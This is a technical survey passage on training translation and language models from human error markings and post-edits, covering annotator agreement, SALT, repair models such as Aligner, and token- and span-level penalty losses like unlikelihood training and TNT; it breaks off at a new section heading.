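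Annotators find it hard to agree on omissions even when they can record them. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared independent annotations of the same translations using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the shares of each annotator's marks that overlap the other's. F1 was 0.45 for ESA marks in general but 0.20 for missing text.

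Incoherence between sentences is even harder to mark. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately incoherent documents, in which the breaks fell between consecutive segments. Annotators marked 2.37 errors per segment in these documents and 2.31 in coherent ones. The marks also did not cluster around the breaks, since half of them fell in the first or last fifth of a segment in both kinds of document. A model trained on such marks would learn nothing about whether sentences fit together.

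### Noise or missed errors

Agreement about ordinary errors is low too. Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of 0.51 for MQM marks, even though they counted two marks as matching if they shared a single character. When the marks also had to have the same severity, F1 fell to 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The alpha values for overall scores were nearly all below 0.667, the customary minimum for tentative conclusions, though they doubt that this threshold is realistic for such a difficult task. The main exception was translation into Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.9. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the annotators consistently scored them zero.

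*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that annotators must decide for themselves both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends. This makes consistent marking harder. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work after two months, only 29% of the marked errors overlapped with an error the same person had marked before, and only 12% also matched in severity and category.

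Low agreement can have two different causes. Annotators may disagree about what is wrong, so that many marks are noise, or they may agree about what is wrong but each overlook many of the errors. Suppose a text contains N errors and two annotators each find a share q of them, independently and without false alarms. Each marks qN errors and they have q²N in common, so a share q of each annotator's marks matches the other's, and F1 is also q. An F1 of 0.51 is therefore what we would expect from two annotators who agree about what is wrong but each miss about half of the errors.

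Noise makes the marked words unreliable for training, while missed errors mainly affect the unmarked ones. The weights that Kreutzer and colleagues used reward every unmarked token, so the model learns to repeat each missed error.

The best evidence that annotators miss errors comes from comparing quick annotators with slow ones. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists annotate English–Russian translations without time pressure. They compared these annotations with existing ESA marks from an annual translation competition and with new ESA marks from a second group whose language skills they had verified.

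| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors found per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Second group, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional linguists, new protocol | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The linguists' marks covered 90% of the competition's marks, but the competition's covered only 21% of the linguists'. Kocmi and colleagues had found the same pattern in German, where a careful set of MQM marks covered 93% of the ESA marks, but the ESA marks covered only 29% of the careful set. The quick annotators seldom marked text that the slow ones accepted, which suggests that the disagreement was not mostly noise.

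The coverage calculation exaggerates the pattern. Both groups of researchers treat a segment without marks as fully covered, which raises the coverage of any sparse set of marks. A dense set will also overlap more of the other marks by chance, especially where one shared character counts as an overlap. Still, a difference of 90% to 21% would be hard to explain by these effects alone.

But the two slower groups' marks show that people also disagree about what is an error. The linguists marked only 65% of what the second group marked, and the second group marked 52% of what the linguists marked. Even people who took more than six minutes over a segment left unmarked about a third of what other careful readers considered errors. Both explanations are therefore partly right, since quick annotators mainly miss errors, while more of the disagreement between slower annotators is about what counts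 as one.

Thorough marking also loses much of its time advantage over correcting. The segments averaged 35 tokens, and six minutes is much longer than the students in the 2020 study needed to correct a sentence. The time per error rises less steeply. Dividing the median times by the average counts gives roughly 50 seconds per error for the competition, 45 for the second group and 80 for the linguists. Equally thorough linguists might well take even longer to write corrections, but Popov and colleagues did not test that.

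### Revising earlier marks

A second look should help if annotators mostly miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional raters translations that already carried MQM marks and let them delete, change or add marks. The existing marks came from the same rater, another rater or an automatic system, and the raters did not know which. The table gives each action as a percentage of the existing marks, first for Chinese–English and then for English–German.

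| | Own marks | Another rater's marks | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81 / 83 | 62 / 67 | 48 / 48 |
| Changed | 8 / 6 | 13 / 12 | 23 / 28 |
| Deleted | 11 / 10 | 25 / 21 | 29 / 25 |
| Added | 30 / 41 | 59 / 55 | 174 / 202 |

When raters reviewed their own marks, they deleted about a tenth and added three or four times as many as they deleted. They deleted more than a fifth of other people's marks and added more than twice that number. Missed errors again outnumbered disputed ones, though there were too many disputed errors to ignore.

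Revision also increased agreement between separate groups of raters. Riley and colleagues used a character-level F1 to compare marks from raters who had not seen each other's work. The F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German when both sides had revised an earlier set of marks. Longer lists of marks overlap more by chance, which could account for some of the increase. But the raters also agreed more often about which of two translations was better, with agreement rising from 0.57 to 0.66 for English–German.

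Raters may accept the marks they are shown, even when those marks are wrong. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false marks, all labelled as major errors, to one document in each language pair. Each mark covered one or two tokens that none of the three original raters had marked. Raters deleted 82% of the false marks in Chinese–English and 71% in English–German, but kept 13% and 25%, respectively, unchanged. A few raters accounted for much of the false marks kept. The median rater kept 9% in Chinese–English and 14% in English–German, while one English–German rater kept 79%.

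Revising automatic marks is the version of the method that takes the least human work, because no person has to make the first pass. It took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German, and the results usually agreed better with marks that people had already revised. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) reports a larger benefit for ESA. Annotators ended up with 1.6 errors per segment when they started with automatic marks, compared with 0.5 when they started without them. They also spent slightly less time on each segment, and the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31.

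Those annotators usually added nothing where the software had marked nothing, which the paper presents as a sign that the software had missed few errors. But in Riley and colleagues' study, people starting from scratch found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. An annotator who adds nothing to an unmarked segment may have checked it carefully or just trusted the software.

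## Training on the corrected text

The simplest way to use a correction is to fine-tune the model on it as target text, as if someone had written it from scratch. Translation researchers tried this early because translators who post-edit produce corrections as part of their daily work. Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, updated translation systems after each post-edit. The updated systems did significantly better than static ones in two language pairs.

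*A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) tested the idea with 29 translation students, who corrected English–German translations of patent titles and abstracts. The system took a training step on each correction before translating the next sentence. For comparison, a different student corrected the same document with a system that never changed. Training on the corrections reduced edits from about 35% of the words to 30%, and clicks and keystrokes per sentence from 73 to 61. It saved no measurable time, though the students became much faster with practice over the five days of the study.

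### How close a correction is to the draft

A correction is much closer to the model's own text than an independent translation is. In the patent study, the static system's drafts were 35% away from the students' corrections, measured in edits per word, and 56% away from the published translations. The students changed a third of the text, but their corrections were still 55% away from the published translations, so the changes brought the wording almost no closer to another translator's.

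The gap between corrected text and independently written text is wider for summaries. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) compared machine-written clinical notes with versions that doctors and scribes had edited, and found that 6% of the tokens had changed on average. The figure was 46% when the comparison was with notes that people had written independently.

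Training changes a model most on tokens to which it assigns low probability. If the target is "Gustave Eiffel's company finished its Paris tower in 1889", then "Gustave", "company" and "finished" may all be unlikely under the model, so much of the training teaches it a different phrasing. If the target is instead the model's own sentence with the year corrected, the only unlikely token should be "89". The kept tokens have little effect on average, because when a model trains on all the text it samples from its own probabilities, the gradients cancel out over many samples.

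Because corrected text stays close to the model's output, it can also keep mistakes such as "Caboano". In another sentence from the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, a TED speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", which the reference translator took to mean the present-day ocean. The model applied "today" to "look" instead, and the editor kept this misreading when changing "heute" (today) to "täglich" (daily).

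Every token of the corrected text has the same weight in the loss, so the unchanged tokens can outweigh the edit, especially in a long text. If the model gives "89" a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.9, the edit accounts for 58% of the loss on the 12-token sentence. The same edit in a 400-token answer accounts for less than 4%.

### SALT: using the draft as well

Yao and colleagues designed Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT), which trains on both the draft and the correction. It first identifies which tokens the editor kept, removed and added. Their software did not record keystrokes, so they recovered the edits with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare protein sequences.

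The algorithm fills in a table. The entry F(i, j) is the best score for aligning the first i tokens of the draft with the first j tokens of the correction. With simple scores of 1 for a match and −1 for a substitution, deletion or insertion, each entry is the largest of three numbers:

- F(i−1, j−1) + 1 if the two tokens match, or F(i−1, j−1) − 1 if they do not
- F(i−1, j) − 1, which deletes a draft token
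- F(i, j−1) − 1, which inserts a correction token

Tracing the best choices back from the last entry gives the alignment. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, replacing "99" with "89" scores 11 − 1 = 10, while deleting "99" and inserting "89" scores 9, so the alignment uses the substitution. Either way, "99" counts as removed and "89" as added.

SALT then trains on kept and added tokens with the usual loss, −log p, and on removed tokens with the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which lowers their probability.

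| | Tokens 1–7 | Token 8 | Tokens 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The Eiffel Tower was completed in 18 | 99 | and stands in Paris |
| Loss on the draft | −log p | −log(1 − p) | −log p |
| Correction | The Eiffel Tower was completed in 18 | 89 | and stands in Paris |
| Loss on the correction | −log p | −log p | −log p |

If the model gives "99" a probability of 0.7, the unlikelihood loss on it is 1.20. The loss lowers the token's logit in proportion to that probability, so its effect shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

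For a single substitution like this one, SALT adds less than it seems to. Raising the probability of "89" already pushes "99" down, and the unlikelihood loss doubles that push. But the first seven tokens appear in both texts, so the push on them doubles too. Training on the draft adds more when an editor removes a longer passage, because most of the removed words follow text that is not in the correction. In an example from Yao and colleagues, "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Only "patient" and "aspirin" count as kept, and the unlikelihood loss applies to "takes", "one" and "daily".

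The alignment can also mark correct words as removed. It has to keep tokens in order, so if an editor moves "stands in Paris" to the front of the sentence, the algorithm cannot match both that phrase and the rest of the sentence. Yao and colleagues warn that large, complex edits may lead to penalties for the wrong tokens, and suggest recording changes as the user makes them.

### Results on clinical notes

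Yao and colleagues trained T5-small, a small language model, to write sections of clinical notes from 52,000 transcribed conversations between doctors and patients. Ten physicians then used the system in their normal work, and they or their scribes corrected its notes without instructions on how to edit. The researchers used 70 of the 215 corrected notes for training, which supplied 1,279 short passages, each with a draft and a correction.

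The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure single-word overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. The new data are corrected notes held out from training, and the old data are notes of the original kind.

| Training | New data | Old data |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 36.1 |
| Corrections only | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| Drafts only | 57.6 | 34.5 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 34.8 |
| Corrections, plus some old data | 59.6 | 35.6 |
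| SALT on new and old data | 60.4 | 36.3 |

SALT beat plain fine-tuning by 0.6 points on the new data, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Mixing in old data helped more, adding 1.8 points to plain fine-tuning. Raising or lowering the weight of the tokens that editors had added left the score within 0.1 points of plain fine-tuning. This weight should matter if the tokens editors kept outweighed their edits in training, but that effect should be mild in these texts, which were only about ten words long.

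The table gives no score for the starting model on the new data because the references are edited versions of that model's own drafts, which would give it an unfair advantage. The table therefore doesn't show whether training improved on the original drafts. To test this, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to rank the notes from four systems. On the new data, GPT-4 ranked SALT first, ahead of both plain fine-tuning and the starting model.

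The researchers also counted how often the retrained models used words that editors had removed or added. SALT's output contained 5% fewer of the removed words than the output of plain fine-tuning, but also 7% fewer of the added ones. SALT did better on medical concepts, with 1% fewer removed concepts and 7% more added ones. Training on drafts alone cut the removed words by 17% but also the added words by 18%, since the drafts do not contain the replacements.

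SALT's advantage over plain fine-tuning did not extend to a larger model. T5-large scored 40.5 on the new data before either kind of training, 64.3 after plain fine-tuning and 63.5 after SALT. T5-large had not written the drafts, so the edits did not correct its own mistakes, and some of its gain probably came from adopting T5-small's wording. In another test, with a small GPT-2 model, SALT scored higher than DPO trained on the same drafts and corrections.

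### Imitation edits

Corrections from doctors are scarce, but summarisation datasets contain many summaries that people wrote from scratch. Yao and colleagues treated these as if they were edits of the model's output. They had the model write its own summary, aligned it with the human one and applied the same losses. They call the results imitation edits.

Like markings simulated from reference translations, imitation edits count many acceptable words as errors. The researchers reduced this problem with two rules. They penalised only runs of at least two unmatched tokens, since single ones were often punctuation or plural endings, and they dropped examples in which more than 60% of the draft was unmatched. The rules lowered the share of changed tokens from 46% to 19% and removed about a fifth of the data. The first rule would not have penalised the Eiffel Tower error, which is a single token.

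Imitation edits brought small gains. On unseen clinical conversations, plain fine-tuning on the human texts raised ROUGE-1 from 36.0 to 36.1, and SALT raised it to 36.6. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the starting model scored 36.4, plain fine-tuning 37.0 and SALT 37.6. The method also brought gains when it reused texts the model had already trained on. More plain fine-tuning on the old clinical notes lowered the score from 36.1 to 35.8, but training only on the aligned drafts, with the human texts used just to sort the model's own words into good and bad, raised it to 37.4.

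### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a small set of corrections can make a model worse at what it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Plain fine-tuning lowered the model's score on the old clinical notes by 1.8 points. SALT reduced the drop to 1.3 points, and adding one old example for every two new ones to SALT's training data eliminated it.

A more extreme test used imitation edits. Yao and colleagues took a model trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries and trained it on XSum, a dataset of very short news summaries. Plain fine-tuning raised its XSum score from 17.4 to 26.6 but lowered its score on the original task from 36.2 to 26.0. With SALT, the score on the original task fell to 28.6. With both SALT and old data, it rose to 37.7, but the XSum score was about a point lower.

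Most of the protection against forgetting thus came from the old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, although some remains because a model's capacity is limited. SALT's smaller effect may come from training on the model's own drafts, since *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found on-policy methods more robust to forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Researchers still disagree about how serious forgetting is, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less of it than people think.

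### A second model that repairs the first

Developers can also train a second model to make the corrections instead of retraining the generator. The second model takes the prompt and the draft as input and learns to produce the corrected text. Translation researchers call this automatic post-editing and have worked on it since the 1990s. It suits companies that buy translations from an outside service and cannot retrain the service's system.

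In *Online Neural Automatic Post-editing for Neural Machine Translation*, Negri, Turchi and colleagues (2018) compared the two uses of the same corrections. They took 5,472 English–Italian segments from an information-technology project, in their original order. After each segment, they updated the translation system, a separate repair model or both. The table gives BLEU scores. The specialised system had already trained on 416,000 segments from the same project.

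| Translation system | Alone | With a repair model that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| General | 40.3 | 47.1 |
| General, learning from corrections | 45.6 | 48.1 |
| Specialised | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| Specialised, learning from corrections | 55.0 | 54.8 |

When training began from the general system, the corrections helped the repair model (47.1) more than the translation system (45.6). Negri and colleagues suggest that the repair model benefits from seeing the draft alongside the correction. But repair did not improve the output of the best translation system, and a repair model that did not keep learning made the output of all four systems worse. The experiment used reference translations in place of real post-edits, so the repair model learned to rewrite drafts more heavily than a human editor would.

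Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, brought the idea to chatbots. They collected answers to 27,000 questions from several open models and had GPT-4, a Llama 2 model and human annotators revise them to be more helpful, harmless and honest. Answers that already met the standard stayed as they were. The repair model, called Aligner, minimises

−log p(correction | question, draft)

The correction model is first trained to copy answers unchanged, and this step improved the final results. Ji and colleagues explain that correcting an answer is easier than producing one, so a small model can correct the output of a large one.

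One Aligner with 7 billion parameters worked with 11 generators, including GPT-4. By the researchers' measure, it improved the helpfulness of their answers by an average of 21.9% and the harmlessness by 23.8%. The paper's headline figure of 68.9% for helpfulness averages separate tests of empathy and reasoning. The gains were uneven, and on one set of harmful questions Aligner made the largest Llama 2 model's answers 6.6% less helpful.

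In *Stream Aligner* (2025), a second model corrects an answer while the generator is still writing it. This model copies each good sentence and rewrites each bad one, and the generator continues from the corrected text, so an early mistake is less likely to cause errors later in the answer.

### When the repair model only copies

A repair model can achieve a low loss by copying the draft, because most of the target text is already in it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA encountered this problem in *HelpSteer3*. One group of annotators commented on chatbot answers, and another edited about 14,500 of the answers to follow the comments. The researchers then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to produce the edited answer from the question, the draft and the comments. The model left about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments described clear problems.

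The researchers had excluded answers that most annotators considered perfect, and the human editors had changed every answer they were given. So copying a whole answer was never correct in training, unlike in Aligner's data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the token-level loss causes the copying. A model that copies gets most tokens right, and the loss gives no extra weight to the few that were edited.

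They fixed this by training a reward model to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones, and then using reinforcement learning. The plain copying stopped, but quality changed little. The score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult chat questions, rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, it fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

### Repairing each output or changing the generator

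Repairing answers at run time requires extra computation for each one, while a retrained generator needs no more computation to run than before. But when the generator is large, training a repair model takes fewer resources than retraining the generator. Ji and colleagues estimate that applying DPO to a 70-billion-parameter generator takes 11.25 times the resources needed to train their 7-billion-parameter Aligner.

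Another comparison used Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Its repaired answers were 23.1% more helpful than those of a version fine-tuned on the correction data, and about equally harmless. Producing the repaired answers took two 7-billion-parameter models instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of repair remains when a model is trained on repaired answers and then used without repair. Their full system wrote several drafts, commented on them, edited them and selected the best result, generating about 16 times as much text as a single answer. It raised a 70-billion-parameter model's Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 92.7. They then fine-tuned the same model on the system's answers to about 22,000 questions. Without any repair, the fine-tuned model scored 88.4, keeping a little under half of the gain while using no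 more computation than an ordinary model.

By 2026, general-purpose language models could repair translations without any training on corrections. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) used a short instruction and one example to prompt GPT-4o-mini to repair English–Korean translations. Three professional translators ranked the results for 886 segments against other versions. The model's repairs ranked 2.39 on average and human post-edits 2.58, where lower is better. Showing the model the whole document improved its rank only to 2.22. Kim and Kim nevertheless consider such repairs too expensive and slow for practical use.

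*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model with 218 billion parameters that the AI company Cohere trained on corrected drafts and also taught to correct its own. Other AI models marked and repaired the model's drafts, and Cohere used the drafts and repaired versions as preference pairs for DPO. This training stage raised the model's score from 76.2 to 80.1 on one set of translations, as judged by a language model. Having the finished model find and repair errors in its own drafts, which is optional, raised its score from 83.6 to 84.4 on a newer and harder test. It also lowered the share of glossary terms translated as instructed from 89.7% to 87.9%. The two gains do not show which approach is better, because they come from different tests and the second was measured on the fully trained model.

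## Training directly on marked spans

Corrections give a model new text to imitate, while markings show only which words of an existing output are wrong. Training on markings alone therefore has to make the unmarked words more likely, the marked words less likely, or both. The simplest way is to multiply each token's log-probability by a weight. Methods differ in how they treat the errors, the correct tokens inside a marked span, and the text that follows an error.

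### Giving errors no weight

Petrushkov and colleagues gave a weight of 1 to every word marked as correct and 0 to all the others. The model learns only from the words marked as correct, although the others remain as context for the words after them. They took translation models trained on text from outside the target field, had them translate sentences from that field, and then trained them on these translations using simulated markings. The table gives BLEU scores.

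| Further training | German–English news | English–Spanish e-commerce |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Own translations, every word weighted 1 | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Own translations, best sentence-level weights | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Own translations, marked words only | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Reference translations | 34.3 | 42.6 |

Nearly half of the gain came from training on the model's own translations without any feedback. The markings still added much more than sentence-level scores did, especially for e-commerce.

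Petrushkov and colleagues then added mistakes to the markings. Leaving out a quarter of the correct words made almost no difference, but when 10% of the approved words were wrong, BLEU fell to 32.0 and 38.1. When half were wrong, the markings were no better than no feedback. Annotators who mark errors instead of correct words approve every error they miss, so if one word in ten is wrong and they miss half of the errors, about 5% of the approved words are wrong.

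Researchers also use zero weights outside translation, when the training text contains deliberate errors. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues taught language models to check their answers to trivia questions. In each training example, the model answers a question, answers a related question as a check, and then answers the original question again. If its first and last answers disagree, it declines to answer. Many examples therefore contain false answers, which the model should learn to reject rather than repeat. The researchers compared training on the whole text, giving zero weight to the false answers, and giving zero weight to everything up to the last false answer. The table shows how a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters handled the test questions.

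| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.5% | 40.8% | 0.7% |
| Whole text | 49.3% | 13.2% | 37.5% |
| False answers ignored | 54.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% |
| Everything up to the last false answer ignored | 55.5% | 19.6% | 24.9% |

Ignoring the false answers made this model answer more often, both correctly and incorrectly, but did not make its answers more accurate. Training on the whole text led to the fewest wrong answers in four of the six models tested. Altinisik and colleagues still prefer to ignore the false answers, because this gave a better balance between avoiding errors and answering questions the model could answer. Their combined score for the two rose in all six models, but only by 0.5 to 1.7 points out of 100.

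*Generate, but Verify* (2025) applies the same loss weights to a model that answers questions about images. The training text has special tokens around each phrase that the image does not support. The phrase has zero weight in the loss, so the model learns to use the special tokens without becoming more likely to produce the false phrase.

### Why a negative weight never stops pushing

Unlike a zero weight, a negative weight lets the model learn that a word is wrong. In the 2020 user study by Kreutzer and colleagues, models trained with weights of 0.5 for correct words and −0.5 for wrong ones scored 0.2 BLEU points higher than models trained with weights of 1 and 0, a small but statistically significant difference.

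A negative weight pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely. The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If a token has probability p, a weight of −1 pushes its logit down in proportion to 1 − p, while the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), pushes it down in proportion to p.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from a weight of −1 | Push from the unlikelihood loss |
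|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With a weight of −1, training minimises log p, where p is the token's probability, and log p has no lower limit. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces log p by 2.3, as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01, even though the model would already rarely produce the token. The unlikelihood loss cannot fall below zero and is already about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so lowering p further barely reduces it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the loss without a lower limit can make training unstable and cause the model to collapse.

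*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two penalties on summaries of news articles and chat conversations. Four language models wrote about 112,000 summaries, and GPT-4o marked the spans that the source did not support. The researchers then fine-tuned the same four models. They used summaries without marks as ordinary target text, and in the other summaries they penalized only the marked tokens. A setting between 0 and 1 divided the weight between the two kinds of summaries.

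Training with a negative weight, which the researchers call gradient ascent, worked only when the errors had 1% of the total weight. With larger shares, its results got worse until the models could no longer write coherent text. The unlikelihood loss still helped when the errors had 70% of the weight. On the chat conversations, it raised a five-point faithfulness score by 0.13 to 0.17 over training on the unmarked summaries alone, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for gradient ascent. GPT-4o supplied both the marks and this score, which may have inflated the gains, but a separate faithfulness metric also improved.

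For a third method, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on good summaries and another on flawed ones, then added part of the first copy's parameter changes to the original model and subtracted part of the second's. On the chat conversations, this method scored higher than the unlikelihood loss for the two larger models (7 and 8 billion parameters) but lower for the two smaller ones. They did not compare any of the methods with DPO.

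### Contrastive markings

A developer who has corrections or reference translations can derive markings from them automatically. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training*, did this to get more out of ordinary fine-tuning. Their method finds the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both the model's translation and the target text, allowing gaps. Tokens in this sequence get a weight of 0.5 and all others −0.5. Training then maximises

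α × (log-probability of the target text) + (1 − α) × (weighted log-probability of the model's translation)

SALT, the method for training on edited clinical notes, also uses both a draft and its correction, but it compares the correction with a fixed draft. Berger and colleagues instead have the model translate all the training sentences again before each pass through the data. In early experiments with fixed translations, the model improved at first and then got worse. Berger and colleagues suspect that fixed markings are safe only for very small datasets, such as the thousand or so sentences in the 2020 study. One possible explanation is that the negative weights in fixed markings keep lowering the probability of tokens that the model has already stopped using. With new translations, an error that the model no longer makes drops out of the training data.

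The researchers measured the results by translation edit rate (TER), where lower is better. TER is the number of edits needed per 100 words to turn the output into the target text.

| Fine-tuning data | Target text only | With markings |
|---|---|---|
| 159,000 TED sentences with independent references | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| 7,000 corrected Wikipedia sentences | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| The same corrections, after the model had learned to imitate the drafts | 30.8 | 30.4 |

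In the last experiment, they first trained their model to imitate the unavailable system that had written the drafts, so that the corrections would better match the model's own errors. They expected this to make the markings more helpful. The imitation made the corrections more useful, lowering TER from 31.3 to 30.8, but the markings then lowered it by only 0.4, the same as with independent references.

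One of their examples shows a benefit and a drawback of automatic markings. The source was "To remove the highlighting, unmark the menu entry". The model translated "unmark" as "markieren" ("mark"), which reversed the instruction. The method correctly penalised both tokens of "markieren". It also penalised "zu entfernen", a good translation of "to remove", because the reference used a different verb, and "den" ("the"), because the reference had "diesen" ("this").

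### Lowering one token without disturbing the rest

A penalty on "99" can lead the model to switch to another wrong year, 1887. Suppose that after "completed in 18" the model gives "99" a probability of 0.6, "87" 0.2 and "89" 0.1, and spreads the last 0.1 over many other tokens. The unlikelihood loss pushes the logit for "99" down by 0.6, "87" up by 0.3 and "89" up by 0.15. "87" starts out twice as likely as "89" and gets twice the push, so its lead grows. If nothing else affected these logits, "87" would be roughly ten times as likely as "89" by the time the probability of "99" had fallen to 0.01, even though the marking gives no reason to favor "87" over "89".

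In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) designed Targeted Negative Training (TNT) to prevent it. TNT sets a target for every token position. At a marked position, the target is the original model's probabilities with the marked token set to zero and the rest scaled up to add to one. In the example, "87" would have a target of 0.5 and "89" a target of 0.25, so the ratio between them stays at two to one. At an unmarked position, the target is the original model's probabilities. The model that meets these targets is closer to the original, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, than any other model that never produces the marked tokens.

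The version of TNT that minimises ordinary cross-entropy against these targets gives the same first push at a marked position as the unlikelihood loss (−0.6, +0.3 and +0.15). Later pushes differ because TNT's target stays fixed, so TNT stops raising the probability of "87" once it reaches its target of 0.5.

The researchers tested TNT on T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on two tasks. The first was writing short news summaries, and an automatic check found made-up details in 21% of them. The second was replying to online comments, and a classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of the replies. They compared TNT with two alternatives, a negative weight on the marked tokens and the unlikelihood loss, each combined with ordinary training on the unmarked tokens. Without that ordinary training, the model soon produced only garbled text.

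The table shows results for replies after each method had removed at least three quarters of the toxicity. The similarity column gives the BLEU overlap between the new replies and the original ones, and the last two columns count obvious faults. The table includes only the TNT variant that removed the most toxicity.

| Training | Toxic replies | Similarity | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
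| None (original model) | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Negative weight | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| TNT | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

TNT had less of an advantage on summaries. At the same level of error reduction, its output was slightly less similar to the original than the unlikelihood loss's output (49.2 against 50.3), but it contained 67 stray "??" instead of 324. Such marks can appear when a loss lowers the probability of an error without controlling where that probability goes. In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter model, TNT kept the output closer to the original only until it had removed half of the errors. Beyond that point, the older losses changed the output less but introduced many more obvious faults.

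TNT needs a copy of the original model during training, which takes more memory and computation. By design, it also passes probability to unmarked errors such as "87". Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi warn that this can make similar, unmarked bad words more common. Developers can mark those words later and train again, because the order in which probabilities are set to zero doesn't change the target.

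### One penalty for the whole span

TNT treats every token in a marked phrase as wrong. Its designers acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a bad phrase may begin with tokens that could also have begun an acceptable one. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the mark on "1899" also covers the correct token "18", and setting that token's probability to zero would rule out the right answer, 1889.

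The unlikelihood loss has the same problem. If the model gives "18" a probability of 0.9 and "99" one of 0.6, applying the loss to each token pushes their logits down by 0.9 and 0.6. The correct token, "18", is pushed down harder because the model is more confident of it. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly objects that the loss penalizes punctuation and other routine tokens most. It also warns that the loss grows without limit as the token's probability p approaches 1, and that training can become unstable. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) traces the instability to the push on the other tokens, which contains the factor p / (1 − p). That factor grows without limit, but it multiplies probabilities that sum to 1 − p, so the upward pushes on the other tokens total p. No push on a logit therefore exceeds 1, though a downward push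 of nearly 1 on a comma can still do harm.

Zhang and colleagues, in the larger translation experiment that favoured error locations over DPO, used a method called Training with Annotations (TWA). Lily Zhang was the lead author of both this work and TNT. TWA penalises the probability of the whole span, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

L = −|w| log(1 − p_span)

The weight w depends on the severity of the error. The loss pushes down the logit of each token t in the span by

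|w| × p_span / (1 − p_span) × (1 − p_t)

For "1899", p_span is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. With a weight of 1, the first two factors come to 0.54 / 0.46, or 1.17.

| Token | Probability | Push from the unlikelihood loss on each token | Push from the span loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.17 × 0.1 = 0.12 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.17 × 0.4 = 0.47 |

The span loss pushes "99" four times as hard as "18". Making either token unlikely is enough to make the whole span unlikely, so the loss can push harder on the token with the lower probability, which is easier to change. The annotator still marks whole words, and training determines which part of the word to change.

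This works only if the model is less confident of the wrong token than of the others in the span. If the model were almost certain of "99" but gave "18" a lower probability, the span loss would mainly push down "18". The less likely token probably is the wrong one in many cases, since the beginning of a word often fits several endings, but the loss does not identify the wrong token.

The span loss also weakens as spans get longer. For a single token, it is identical to the unlikelihood loss. For five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, p_span is only 0.08, and each token gets a push of 0.03 instead of 0.6. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop the model from repeating the exact phrase, which was already unlikely. But if an annotator marks a long false claim, the model could make the same claim in many other wordings, and this small a penalty will do little to discourage them. A larger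 weight would strengthen the push, but equally for every token in the span.

### Tokens after an error

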